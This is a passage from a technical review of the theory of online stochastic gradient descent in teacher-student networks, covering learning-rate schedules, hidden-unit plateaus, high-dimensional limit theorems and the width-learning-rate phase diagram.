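The result E ≈ σ²N/μ agrees with a classical law of statistics. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, gives this law as an excess error of m/(2t) for a model with m parameters and t examples. Error here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output. The law assumes that the model can represent the true rule and that training finds the most likely parameters for all the examples together. For a linear student with Gaussian noise, this error is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The excess is therefore E/(2σ²), which equals N/(2μ) with the best schedule, as the law predicts.

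With the best schedule, online learning therefore does almost as well as fitting all the examples at once, even though it uses each example only once. When N is large and α exceeds one, fitting all the examples by least squares gives E = σ²/(α − 1). For σ² = 1, this is 0.111 at α = 10 and 0.0101 at α = 100, compared with 0.113 and 0.0104 for the online student. The errors are this close only when the labels are noisy, because with exact labels least squares needs just N examples to find the weights exactly.

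The law holds only when there are many examples per parameter. Müller and colleagues tested it on small classification networks, each trained repeatedly on a fixed set of up to 32,768 examples. In a network with 108 parameters the error should fall as 54/t, and they measured 57/t, but only above about 3,000 examples, or 28 per parameter. Below about 400 examples they found a coefficient of 24, which they attribute to hidden units that had not yet taken on separate roles. In between, the error fell faster than 1/t.

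Online learning needs more examples when the labels are yes-or-no. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky, in *On-line Learning of Dichotomies*, studied a perceptron whose weight vector they rescaled to length one after every update. Even without label noise, a constant learning rate η left an error proportional to η. The best schedule of the form 1/α gave an error of 1.27/α, against 0.625/α for learning from all the examples at once, so the online student needs about twice as many examples to reach the same error. When a fixed fraction of the labels was wrong, the lowest excess error they could reach fell only as 1/√α.

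A decaying learning rate also explains an earlier result for the ordinary perceptron rule, whose error falls as α^(−1/3). The rule keeps η constant, but the weight vector's length grows as α^(1/3), so each update turns the vector through a smaller and smaller angle and the effective learning rate decays.

If the input variances are unequal, the parameter count is no longer the right measure. Bordelon and Mori assume that the variance of the k-th direction falls as k^(−b) and its contribution to the target as k^(−a). For a constant rate and T steps with m examples each, they find an excess error that scales as

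(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + σ²η/m

The first term depends only on the product of rate and steps, which is rescaled time up to a constant factor. The second term is the noise floor. The best constant rate therefore falls as a power of the planned length of training. With a = 3.5 and b = 2, the error at that rate falls as T^(−0.56), and the best schedule improves this to T^(−0.71). That schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so it requires deciding in advance when to stop.

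### Three hidden units

Networks with hidden units go through a stage that the linear student does not have. Saad and Solla used the small-η equations to study it for three student and three teacher units, with teacher vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Early in training all the student units become nearly identical. Each of them imitates the same mixture of the three teacher units, and the equations have a fixed point there with every Q equal to 1/(2K − 1) = 0.2 and every R equal to 1/√(K(2K − 1)) ≈ 0.258. The generalization error at this point is

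(K/π) [π/6 − K arcsin(1/(2K))]

which is 0.0203 for K = 3. This is the height of the plateau in the learning curve.

The fixed point is unstable. If one student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows exponentially. To first order it does not change the error, so the curve stays flat while the units are already separating. The time constant of this growth is

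(π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

in rescaled time, or 21.7 for K = 3. The difference therefore grows by a factor of e every 217N examples at η = 0.1 and every 2,170N at η = 0.01. Saad and Solla's small-η analysis predicts that the time spent on the plateau is proportional to 1/η, and their solutions of the full equations at several rates agreed. The time also depends on how large the differences are at the start, which is where the number of inputs comes in again.

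The variance term raises the plateau slightly, by about 0.81Δ, where Δ is the squared length that the term adds to each student vector outside the span of the teacher's vectors. Larger rates increase Δ, so they give a shorter but slightly higher plateau.

After the plateau, a student with as many units as the teacher converges to zero error at any constant learning rate η below a maximum. A student with fewer units always has some error, so its single-example gradients never vanish, which has much the same effect as label noise. A constant rate then leaves an extra error proportional to η and to the number of missing units. Saad and Solla kept the rate at η₀ until specialization had begun, at a time α₀, and then lowered it as η₀/(α − α₀)^z. The error reached its minimum for 0 < z ≤ 1, and did so fastest at z = ½.

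That seems to conflict with the linear student, for which 1/α is best. *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, by Leen, Schottky and Saad, gives a probable explanation. It solves the late-stage equations for a student that matches a noisy teacher and learns at a rate of η₀/α. The error falls as 1/α only if η₀ exceeds a critical value, which is 1.36 for one hidden unit and π/(4/√3 − 2) ≈ 10.2 for any larger number. With several units, errors in different units can nearly cancel, so they hardly affect the output and the student corrects them very slowly. Saad and Solla's schedules start from the constant rate η₀, which must be below about 1.8 for a matched student with K = 3 to converge. A 1/α schedule with so small a constant is far too slow, whereas 1/√α has no critical constant to exceed.

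The noise variance multiplies the error but doesn't change the critical constant or the best one. For one hidden unit, the best constant is 2.72 and the resulting error is σ²/(2α), which matches the parameters-over-examples law. For two units, the law gives 2σ²/(2α) = σ²/α, but the error under the best single schedule is about three times as large, because the same rate is used for two sets of directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 14. Leen and colleagues caution that in many cases a network takes prohibitively long to reach the late stage that their formulas describe.

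### Small steps at a fixed network size

The physicists' derivation of a differential equation requires a large number of inputs, but an older theory requires only small steps. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed how to find the zero of a function from noisy measurements by taking shrinking steps, and SGD is the special case in which the function is the gradient. Their standard conditions are that the step sizes add up to infinity and that their squares have a finite sum. When the rate changes, rescaled time is the running sum of the steps, so the first condition ensures that it grows without limit and the weights do not stop short of the target. This is why rates falling faster than 1/α fail, as Barkai and colleagues found, with a final error that depends on the starting point. The second condition limits the total noise. It is stricter than necessary for the average error to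 vanish, since a 1/√α schedule violates it and still converges on average.

Later mathematicians developed this into the ODE method, which treats the updates as Euler steps, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, with random errors added. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) explains that one must establish stability, meaning that the weights stay bounded, before the ODE can describe their long-run behavior. A 2000 theorem by Borkar and Meyn derives stability from the behavior of a related ODE.

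The averaging works as it did for large N, but now N is fixed and the small quantity is the step size s = η/N. Over 1/s examples, the weights move by an amount of order one, while the random parts of the updates add up to about √(1/s) × s = √s. Only the mean motion remains as s goes to zero. The natural time in this theory is sμ, which equals ηα.

Heskes and Kappen (1991) also described the randomness around the mean path. As Leen and colleagues present the method, it starts from a master equation for how the probability distribution of the weights changes at each step, then splits the weights into a deterministic path and a fluctuation proportional to the square root of the learning rate. The path follows the gradient of the average error, and near a minimum the fluctuations are approximately Gaussian. The method does not use a large-N limit, but its equations for the distribution are much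 harder to solve than those for a few overlaps.

In the linear student, either a large N or a small η suppresses randomness. With exact labels, by the time E has fallen by a factor of e, a single run typically differs from the average by a relative amount of about √(2η(2 − η)/N). This gives the earlier figure of 4.5% for a thousand inputs at η = 1, and 6% for ten inputs at η = 0.01. A small network trained slowly enough therefore follows its smooth curve almost as well as a large one trained fast. Barkai and colleagues make the same point about their perceptron. The full learning curve requires large N, but the late-stage results at small η do not, and their simulation with 50 inputs matched the predicted 1.27/α.

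### Which limit comes first

Taking N to infinity and then η to zero gives gradient flow, and so does taking the step size s to zero at fixed N. *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that finite-dimensional descriptions of SGD generally rely on vanishing learning rates, while the high-dimensional equations retain correction terms from the noise. These corrections disappear only when η = sN is small, which is a stricter condition than small s. With a step of 0.001 per example, a student with ten inputs has η = 0.01 and stays very close to gradient flow. With a thousand inputs, η = 1 and the variance term halves the speed of learning. With 3,000 inputs, the student diverges.

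If the step size goes to zero first, reaching any positive τ takes τN/η examples, which is infinite in the limit. Online learning takes one step per example, so the run time is infinite too. Gradient flow still gives the order in which the student learns things and how long each takes relative to the others. It cannot predict a noise floor, a largest stable rate or a best rate, which all come from the variance term, and it cannot distinguish a method that needs N examples from one that needs N².

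Werfel and colleagues give an example of the last point. Weight perturbation, a trial-and-error rule, needs far more examples than gradient descent when each method uses its best rate. When both use the same, sufficiently small rate, they have the same learning curve, except that weight perturbation keeps a residual error. The same is true of node perturbation, which adds the random changes to the outputs instead of the weights.

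In their simulations of a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, the learning curves for gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation separated as the learning rate rose. At a rate of 0.0004 the three curves were indistinguishable. At 0.004 weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation also failed, while gradient descent still learned.

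## Proofs that the equations hold for large inputs

The averaging argument does not show that a single run of a nonlinear network follows the predicted curve. Once a run strays slightly from the curve, it moves in a slightly different direction, and the deviations could in principle build up. Proofs now rule this out over a fixed span of learning time α = μ/N, for networks whose number of hidden units K stays fixed as the number of inputs N grows.

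### Runs that escape to infinity

In an early proof from physics, *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, Reents and Urbanczik (1998) gave conditions under which a finite set of order parameters evolves deterministically as N goes to infinity. They mainly require a global bound on the average size of the change that one example causes. Without it, convergence may hold only in probability, which is weaker than convergence on average. Suppose, for example, that a network follows the deterministic curve with probability 1 − 1/√N and otherwise ends up with a squared weight length of Q = N. Almost every large network then follows the curve, but the average of Q over all runs is about √N, which goes to infinity.

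Escapes of this kind can happen in simple models. One example is a student and teacher with one hidden unit each and the activation function g(x) = x². When Q is large, δ is close to −2x³, so the learning term in the equation for Q is about −12ηQ² and the variance term is about +60η²Q³. Above Q ≈ 0.2/η the variance term is larger, and Q reaches infinity at a finite α. At η = 0.01 the boundary is near Q = 20. A large network that starts well below it follows the solution of the equations, but a small one has some chance of crossing it after a few unlucky examples. Every proof in this area therefore needs some way to keep the order parameters bounded.

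### A bound for two-layer networks

Goldt and colleagues keep them bounded by restricting the activation function. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, fresh for every example, and any label noise is also Gaussian.
- The activation function is bounded, and so are its first and second derivatives.
- The order parameters have definite, bounded values at the start.
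- K, M, the learning rates and the noise level stay finite as N grows.

The erf function satisfies the second assumption, but linear units and the ReLU do not. Random starting weights are compatible with the third assumption if the differential equations start from the overlaps in that particular run.

Let m(μ) be the list of order parameters after μ examples. It includes the student's output weights, which may also learn, with steps of order 1/N. Let m*(α) be the solution of the differential equations. For any fixed time T there is a constant C(T), which does not depend on N, such that

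⟨|m(μ) − m*(μ/N)|⟩ ≤ C(T)/√N for every μ up to NT

The average is over runs, so the bound on the typical distance between a run and the curve halves whenever N quadruples. The bound applies to each point in time separately, so it does not directly limit the largest deviation during a run.

The first two steps of the proof bound the errors in the averaging argument. The first step compares the mean change per example with the right-hand side of the differential equations divided by N. The two differ by at most a constant times N^(−1.5), so over NT examples the differences add up to at most order T/√N. The second step bounds the random remainder of each change, whose mean square is at most of order 1/N². Because the remainders mostly cancel, they add up to about √(T/N) after NT examples.

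The last step bounds how much existing deviations can grow. The right-hand sides of the equations are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the rates of change at two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. A deviation can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) up to time T, regardless of N. Since the errors that cause it are of order 1/√N, the total deviation is also of order 1/√N.

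Goldt and colleagues organize their proof with a technique that Wang, Hu and Lu devised for the online training of generative adversarial networks. It places two artificial processes between the real run and the solution of the equations. One takes the theoretical mean steps but keeps the run's actual random remainders, and the other has no randomness. Comparing neighbours in this chain isolates one source of error at a time. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought it explained this part and the start of the variance calculation too briefly, and pointed out that the initial order parameters need not be independent of the first update. Fixing the parameters' starting values removes this difficulty, because a constant is uncorrelated with everything.

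### Which quantities form a closed system

The theorem for two-layer networks takes the order parameters R and Q as given. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, asked more generally which quantities follow their own differential equations when a model trains online. They call such quantities summary statistics, which can be overlaps, squared lengths, individual output weights or the expected loss.

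Write s for the step size, which is η/N in the networks considered so far, and Φ for the expected loss. Let V be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, the difference between a single-example gradient and the gradient of Φ. If u is a smooth function of the weights w, a Taylor expansion to second order gives its mean change per unit of rescaled time, which is 1/s examples:

−∇Φ·∇u + (s/2) Σₐᵦ Vₐᵦ ∂²u/∂wₐ∂wᵦ

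The first term is the change under gradient flow. The second, which Ben Arous and colleagues call the population corrector, generalizes the variance term. A finite set of statistics forms a closed system if, as N grows, both this expression and the covariance of the statistics' random changes approach functions of the statistics alone. Both conditions need to hold only while the statistics stay bounded, so this theorem covers ReLU networks, which the theorem by Goldt and colleagues does not.

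The corrector is zero for an overlap R = J·B because R is linear in the student's weights. For the squared length J·J, the second derivative with respect to each weight is 2, so the corrector is s times the total variance of the gradient noise. Each of the N weights contributes a variance of order one, so the corrector is of order sN = η.

This identifies a critical step size, the scaling of s with N at which the corrector neither vanishes nor diverges. In these models it is 1/N. With a smaller step, such as N^(−1.5), the corrector vanishes and the statistics follow gradient flow, but one unit of rescaled time takes N^1.5 examples. With a larger step, the limit may not exist. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that each problem has only one scaling at which a correction can remain in the limit.

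Their simplest example shows how much the correction can matter. Each example is an N × N matrix, the sum of a fixed pattern λbbᵀ and fresh Gaussian noise with variance one in every entry. Here b is an unknown vector of length one and λ is the strength of the signal. The model learns a vector x by minimizing the squared difference between xxᵀ and each matrix. Two statistics suffice, the overlap m = x·b and the squared length r of the part of x perpendicular to b. With step size η/N and rescaled time τ, they follow

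dm/dτ = 4m(λ − m² − r)

dr/dτ = −8(m² + r)(r − η)

Under gradient flow η is zero, so r goes to zero and m² to λ, and the model finds the pattern however weak it is. At the critical step size, r goes to η and m² to λ − η. If λ is below η, the only stable outcome is m = 0. For λ = 0.8, the overlap m is 0.89 under gradient flow, 0.55 at η = 0.5, and zero at η = 1. The threshold λ = 1 at η = 1 corresponds to a classical transition in statistics, below which the leading eigenvector of a noisy matrix carries no information about the pattern.

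The correction hurts learning more when the data are arrays with three or more dimensions, because it creates an additional pair of unstable fixed points at a non-zero overlap. A model that starts with an overlap below that value loses it. As η goes to zero, this threshold moves to zero overlap and disappears.

### Close to a fixed point

In all of these examples, the random part of the motion is of order √s, so it disappears in the large-N limit and leaves an ordinary differential equation. But near a fixed point the mean change also vanishes, and the random changes determine what happens next. Seeing them requires multiplying the distance from the fixed point by 1/√s, or roughly √N.

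Under this magnification the limit is a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise acts continuously alongside the mean motion. In the matrix example with η = 1, the magnified overlap M = √N × m near zero follows

dM = 4(λ − 1)M dτ + 2√2 dW

once r has settled at 1. Here dW is the increment of Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If λ is below 1, the mean motion pulls the overlap back towards zero, and the overlap m keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 1/√(N(1 − λ)). For λ = 0.8 and N = 1,500 that is about 0.06. If λ is above 1, the mean motion amplifies any small overlap exponentially, which is how the model gets away from a random start, though this takes longer as N grows.

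The noise in these equations can also be degenerate, meaning it acts only in some directions or vanishes at certain points. A degenerate process may stay near an unstable fixed point for a very long time, which helps explain an unexpected result for neural networks.

### Random starts that end in poor classifiers

Ben Arous and colleagues applied their theorem to a version of the XOR problem, the standard example of a classification task that a single layer of weights cannot perform. The inputs form four equally likely Gaussian clusters, centred at +a, −a, +b and −b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The two a-clusters belong to one class and the two b-clusters to the other, so no flat boundary separates the classes.

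The student has K = 4 ReLU hidden units, and training adjusts both layers with weight decay. A ReLU unit whose weights point along +a responds to the +a cluster and outputs zero for the −a cluster, so a good classifier needs at least one unit for each cluster, and four are just enough. The closed system has 22 statistics: four output weights, eight overlaps with a and b, and ten inner products between the remaining parts of the weight vectors.

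The equations become tractable if the spread of the clusters goes to zero after N has gone to infinity. They have 39 connected sets of fixed points when there are four units and the decay is weak enough. Of these, 24 are stable, one for each way of assigning the four units to the four clusters. Training from Gaussian random weights reaches one of these 24 with probability 3/32, or about 9%, and otherwise goes to a classifier whose error does not shrink as N grows.

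The fraction 3/32 comes from counting signs. The initial sign of a unit's output weight determines which class the unit supports, and the sign of its overlap determines which of that class's two clusters it learns. Two of the four output weights must be positive and two negative, which has probability 6/16. The two units supporting each class must then learn different clusters, which has probability ½ for each class. The product, 6/16 × ½ × ½, is 3/32.

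More units make a complete set of signs more likely. Ben Arous and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of success at any fixed K, which gives about 62% for eight units and 96% for sixteen, although four units are enough to represent the solution.

These odds are consistent with self-averaging. A large network follows a deterministic curve from its starting point, but the starting point remains random because the network has only a few output weights, and their signs do not average out. The poor classifiers are unstable fixed points, so a network could leave them eventually. In a simpler problem with two clusters and two hidden units, half of all random starts lead to a classifier that gets half of the data wrong, and the noise near the fixed points is degenerate. Escape is impossible if the clusters have no spread, and with some spread it takes far longer than the time over which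 the differential equations apply.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

All of these calculations assumed Gaussian data, but real inputs are rarely Gaussian. *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) proved that the differential equations depend on the noise in the inputs only through its mean and variance. Inputs of +1 and −1 with equal probability give the same curves and the same critical step size as Gaussian inputs, and so do inputs from a skewed distribution with the same mean and variance.

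The theorem covers models whose loss depends on the data through a fixed number of weighted sums, including two-layer networks of fixed width. Its main conditions are:

- The noise in different inputs is independent.
- The loss is smooth, and the input distribution has enough finite moments (24 for logistic regression).
- Neither the starting weights nor the fixed vectors that define the task concentrate on a few inputs.

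The last condition makes precise Mace and Coolen's warning about uneven weight vectors. In a vector of length one, no entry may exceed N^(−½+ζ), where ζ is less than 1/8. At N = 10,000 this allows entries of up to about 0.03, roughly three times the size of each entry in a perfectly even vector. Random starting weights satisfy the condition with high probability.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the weights stay spread out during training, because an unlucky sequence of examples might otherwise concentrate them on a few inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath bounded the growth of every weight over a number of examples proportional to N. This confirms one form of an earlier conjecture that a network's hidden sums stay Gaussian during online learning.

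The result fails if the initial weights are concentrated on a few inputs, as has been demonstrated in phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from the squares of its inner products with the data. Concentrating the weights can change the averages in the equations. If a student has all its weight on one input that is +1 or −1, then ⟨x⁴⟩ = Q², whereas the Gaussian value is 3Q². For Gaussian data, all starting points with the same overlaps lead to the same curve, but for other data they may not.

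The behaviour near fixed points also depends on the input distribution, even for well-spread weights. For skewed inputs, the average of a nonlinear function of a weighted sum differs from its Gaussian value by about 1/√N. This difference disappears from the ordinary differential equation, but it becomes a drift of order one when the neighbourhood of a fixed point is magnified by √N. Gheissari and Jagannath proved this for a single unit with activation x³ + x² − 3x − 1. Their result therefore justifies using Gaussian equations for the main part of the learning curve, but not when a network leaves an unstable fixed point.

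### Inputs with unequal variances

Independence is the most restrictive of these conditions, since neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated. Correlated Gaussian inputs become independent, with unequal variances, when the coordinates are rotated to the principal directions of the data. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) derives the equations for correlated Gaussian data. Its theorem covers linear and logistic regression, phase retrieval and other models with a fixed number of weighted sums.

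A few overlaps are no longer enough, because training reduces the weight error faster in directions with high variance. Let vᵢ be the variance in the i-th principal direction and Eᵢ the linear student's squared weight error in that direction. With exact labels and large N, the equations are

dEᵢ/dα = −2ηvᵢEᵢ + (η²/N) vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼEⱼ

The sum over j is twice the generalization error, so errors in one direction add noise in all the others. There is one equation for each of the N directions. If all the variances equal one, adding the equations gives dE/dα = −(2η − η²)E again. For nonlinear models each Eᵢ becomes a small matrix of overlaps, but the number of equations still grows in proportion to N.

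Collins-Woodfin and colleagues prove that the model's overlaps stay within N^(−ε) of the solution of the equations for some positive ε. Unlike the bound of Goldt and colleagues, this bound holds at all times up to T at once, and the probability that it fails falls faster than any power of 1/N. The proof assumes that the weights do not become very large before T, which is guaranteed if the loss grows no faster than quadratically and the model's other regularity conditions hold everywhere.

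Adding up the N equations for the linear student gives

dE/dα = −η(2 − ηv̄) Σⱼ vⱼEⱼ

where v̄ is the average variance. The weight error therefore shrinks if η is below 2/v̄, whatever the largest variance. In numerical solutions for logistic regression with N = 1,000, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues changed the largest variance while keeping the average at one, and the highest rate at which the distance to the teacher still shrank stayed at about 12. The best rate and the speed of learning did change.

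For the linear student, the condition is that the actual step size s = η/N is less than 2 divided by the total variance. The number of inputs affects this condition only through the total variance, so the ratio that Valeyre used, the total variance divided by the largest variance, can replace N as an effective dimension.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001. The total variance is 109.9, which is also the effective dimension. If the student starts with the same squared error in every direction and s = 1/109.9, then according to the equations the generalization error falls by about 83% after 500 examples. With equal variances and the best learning rate, 500 examples would reduce it by only 5%. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of e only about every 60,000 examples, because the student still has to learn 9,900 weak directions. The effective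 dimension therefore gives the number of examples needed for the early gains but not for the whole task.

The simple formula for the stable step also assumes that no single direction holds a large share of the variance. When the variances fall as 1/i², the formula gives an upper limit of 1.22 for s, twice the limit that Valeyre calculated.

An extreme case is data in which neighbouring inputs are almost identical, such as closely spaced measurements of a smooth curve. *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance* (Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He, 2023) studies linear regression on such inputs. It assumes that their moments up to the eighth order vary smoothly from one input to the next, but not that the inputs are Gaussian. As N grows, the list of weight errors becomes a function of position along the curve, and the limit is a differential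 equation for that function, which amounts to infinitely many equations.

In this setting the largest variance and the total variance both grow in proportion to N, so the effective dimension stays bounded. A large N therefore does not suppress the randomness by itself, and the limit also requires the number of examples to go to infinity with suitably small steps. The form of the limit depends on the label noise. The weights follow a deterministic curve when the noise is weak and a stochastic differential equation when it is moderate, and their motion is purely random when it is very strong. Noise accumulates more slowly than signal, so it affects the limit only if its level grows with the size of the problem.

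### A model with one product per input

In the models so far, the loss depends on the trainable input weights only through a fixed number of weighted sums. This is not true of diagonal linear networks, although their output is a linear function of the input. The weight on input i is the product uᵢvᵢ of two trainable parameters (vᵢ is not a variance here), so a model with N inputs has 2N parameters. Researchers study these models because training them with SGD tends to find sparse solutions, in which most of the products are close to zero.

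The rate at which a product changes depends on the sizes of its two factors, so two networks with the same products, and hence the same error, can learn at different speeds, and no small set of overlaps determines how training proceeds. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead track how the parameters are distributed across the inputs. This distribution evolves over time according to a deterministic partial differential equation, and from its solution they calculate the error and the average curvature of the loss.

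They also derive a stochastic differential equation for the individual parameters. It represents SGD noise at step sizes too large for gradient flow to be accurate, including those at which training diverges. Up to any fixed time T, the error and curvature in a real run stay within C × N^(−ε) of both descriptions, for any ε below ½. The theorem requires independent Gaussian inputs whose total variance grows in proportion to N. They note that if the variance grows more slowly, a useful limit may require other scalings of the step size. The effective dimension raises the same difficulty for linear regression.

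### The constant and the time limit

These theorems guarantee that the deviation shrinks as N grows, but they do not give its size for a particular network. Ben Arous and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and Goldt and colleagues leave C(T) unspecified. The factor e^(LT) in the standard argument makes the bound very pessimistic. With L = 1 and T = 10, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound would fall below one only when N approached 500 million.

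Actual deviations can be far smaller than the general argument allows. For the linear student with exact labels, η = 1 and a starting error of E = 1, the spread of E between runs is about e^(−α)√(2α/N). It peaks at α = ½, where it equals 0.61/√N, or 0.02 for a thousand inputs, and then shrinks as training continues. This is because the student's errors decay, whereas the general argument also covers errors that grow.

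A bound on the absolute deviation is also of little use when the error is small. At α = 10 the student's E has fallen to about 0.00005, far below 0.02, so even a tight bound of the form C/√N would allow a run with hundreds of times the predicted error. The actual spread there is 14% of the predicted value for N = 1,000, which would be easy to see on a logarithmic plot.

The restriction to a fixed T has more serious consequences, because a network of any given size may eventually diverge from its curve. For the linear student at η = 1.99, just below the limit of 2, the differential equation predicts that E falls slowly, to 14% of its starting value at α = 100. For Gaussian inputs and N = 100, however, the exact average of E over runs is about 375 times its starting value, because the largest safe rate at that size is only 1.96. At N = 10,000 the largest safe rate is 1.9996, and the average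 E falls to 15%, close to the prediction. For every fixed T, the two agree once N is large enough, but no single N is large enough for every T.

Noise floors and other final errors are limits of the differential equations as α goes to infinity, so a theorem for fixed T does not cover them directly. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues prove a long-run result for the version of their model in which each weight is a difference of two squares and all parameters start at one. If the step size is below a certain constant, the error falls exponentially to zero with high probability. But the proof is about the stochastic differential equation, which they have shown to match SGD only up to a fixed T. For sufficiently regular problems, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues extend their comparison with SGD to values of α that grow as log N. Near an unstable fixed point, a deviation of order 1/√N also takes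 roughly log N to become visible.

The constant C(T) also depends on the number of hidden units K, and a theorem that holds K fixed does not show how quickly C(T) grows with K.

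## How network width and learning rate set the number of examples

A student with N inputs and K hidden units has KN weights, so the number of weights can grow with either K or N. If K is fixed, measuring learning time in units of N examples or KN examples makes no difference to the limit. If K grows, the two units differ by a growing factor, and the right choice depends on the learning rate and on how the output combines the hidden units.

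### The number of weights divided by the learning rate

Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, analysed a student whose output is the average of its hidden units instead of their sum. The teacher also averages over its M units, so labels and outputs keep the same size however wide the networks are. Each hidden unit contributes 1/K of the student's output, and the gradient for its weights has the same factor. One example therefore changes them by

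Jᵢ(μ+1) = Jᵢ(μ) + (η/KN) δᵢ ξ

where δᵢ is still the output error times the slope of the activation function. The inner products that gave the earlier equations now give

ΔRᵢₙ = (η/KN) δᵢyₙ

ΔQᵢₖ = (η/KN)(δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ) + (η²/K²N) δᵢδₖ

If each example advances a time variable t by η/(KN), the large-N limit is

dRᵢₙ/dt = ⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = ⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + ⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + (η/K)⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

One unit of t takes KN/η examples, the number of weights divided by the learning rate. The number of examples therefore grows in proportion to the size of the network at a fixed learning rate and as 1/η at a fixed size, which combines the two scalings derived earlier.

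The variance term depends on width and learning rate only through η/K, so doubling K weakens it as much as halving η does.

Veiga and colleagues proved that single runs follow these equations even when K grows with N. Write h for the time by which one example advances the clock. Their theorem allows any h that satisfies, for some constant c,

h ≥ c × max(η/KN, η²/K²N)

The two entries are the sizes of the learning term and the variance term for one example. If h were much smaller than either of them, the change per unit of time would go to infinity with N, and no limiting equation would exist. Under this condition, the average over runs of the largest deviation among all the overlaps is at most

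e^(Cτ) log(K) √h

at every example up to time τ. For learning rates up to about K, the best choice is h = η/(KN). Apart from h, the width enters only through log K, which is 3.5 for 32 hidden units and 6.9 for 1,000. The earlier bound for fixed K has a constant that depends on K in an unspecified way, so it cannot cover networks that widen as N grows.

The activation function and the right-hand sides of the equations must be Lipschitz continuous, which holds for the erf function. For ReLU units, the right-hand sides are not Lipschitz continuous when two student vectors point in exactly the same direction. Veiga and colleagues also report that their proof closes gaps in the proof by Goldt and colleagues, particularly in bounding the lengths of the student's weight vectors.

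The bound is small whenever η/(KN) is small, whether because N is large, K is large or η is small. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* uses this to describe gradient flow, high-dimensional inputs and very wide networks with one set of equations. In one test, students with ten hidden units and few inputs trained at η = 0.05 on a noisy five-unit teacher. Runs with different N but the same starting overlaps followed the same curve in t, and N changed only the number of examples per unit of t.

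### The phase diagram

Veiga and colleagues let the network width K grow as N^κ and the learning rate scale as N^(−δ), where the exponent δ is unrelated to the error terms δᵢ. One example then changes the overlaps by about N^(−(1+κ+δ)) through the learning term and by about N^(−(1+2(κ+δ))) through the variance term, so the sum κ + δ determines which term matters.

A network with N = 1,000 inputs and K = 32 hidden units has 32,000 weights, and κ is close to ½ because 32 is about √1,000. For this network, the table gives the number of examples over which each term changes the overlaps by an amount of order one.

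| Learning rate η | κ + δ | Learning term, KN/η | Variance term, K²N/η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 320,000 | 102 million |
| 1 | 0.50 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 32 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 178 | −0.25 | 180 | 32 |
| 1,000 | −0.50 | 32 | 1 |

When κ + δ is positive, the student learns much faster than noise builds up. One unit of t takes N^(1+κ+δ) examples, and the variance term shrinks as N^(−(κ+δ)). In the limit, a student with at least as many hidden units as the teacher can reach zero error even when the labels are noisy. Veiga and colleagues call this perfect learning.

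When κ + δ = 0, both terms act over the same N examples, and noisy labels leave an error that more training doesn't remove. Veiga and colleagues call this line "plateau", which refers to the noise floor described earlier, not the plateau that ends when hidden units specialize. Saad and Solla's equations, with K and η fixed, correspond to the point κ = δ = 0.

Between −½ and 0, noise dominates. At η = 178, the squared lengths of the student's vectors change by order one within about 32 examples, while their overlaps with the teacher change by only about 0.2. The ratio of the overlap change to the length change falls to zero as N grows, so in the limit the weights keep moving but the overlaps stay at their initial values.

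At κ + δ = −½, a single example is enough to change Q by an amount of order one, so there are no longer many examples to average over. Below this line, the theorem doesn't guarantee any differential equation. Both of these regions require a learning rate that grows faster than the width, which is unusual in practice.

The exponents describe how a family of networks grows. A network with N = 1,000, K = 32 and η = 1 could belong to a family in which K stays at 32 or to one in which K grows as √N. As N increases, the variance term stays the same in the first family but shrinks toward zero in the second. For a single network, the relevant quantities are KN/η and η/K.

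Perfect learning also takes more examples. Loureiro (2022), in seminar slides with the same title as the paper, calls this a fundamental trade-off: lowering the rate by a factor of N^δ takes N^δ times as many samples. Veiga and colleagues therefore recommend staying in the perfect-learning region but close to its edge. Width does not change the trade-off found for the linear student. The noise floor is proportional to σ²η/K and a unit of t takes KN/η examples, so their product is proportional to σ²N for any K and η.

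The simulations support the predictions best when K is fixed. With eight student units, four teacher units and δ = ½, the final error should fall as N^(−0.5), and the fitted exponents were −0.46, −0.49 and −0.50 at three noise levels. With δ = ¼, the predicted exponent is −0.25, and the fitted exponents were −0.20, −0.30 and −0.20.

In the noise-dominated region, the agreement was poor at moderate sizes. This is expected because the bound for δ = −⅜ shrinks only as N^(−⅛), which is still 0.35 at N = 4,000. For widths that grow with N, Veiga and colleagues simulated only N = 100 and did not solve the equations, whose number grows as K². At that size, networks in the noise-dominated region still learned about as well as networks with κ = δ = 0, so these runs do not test that part of the diagram.

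### When the output is a sum

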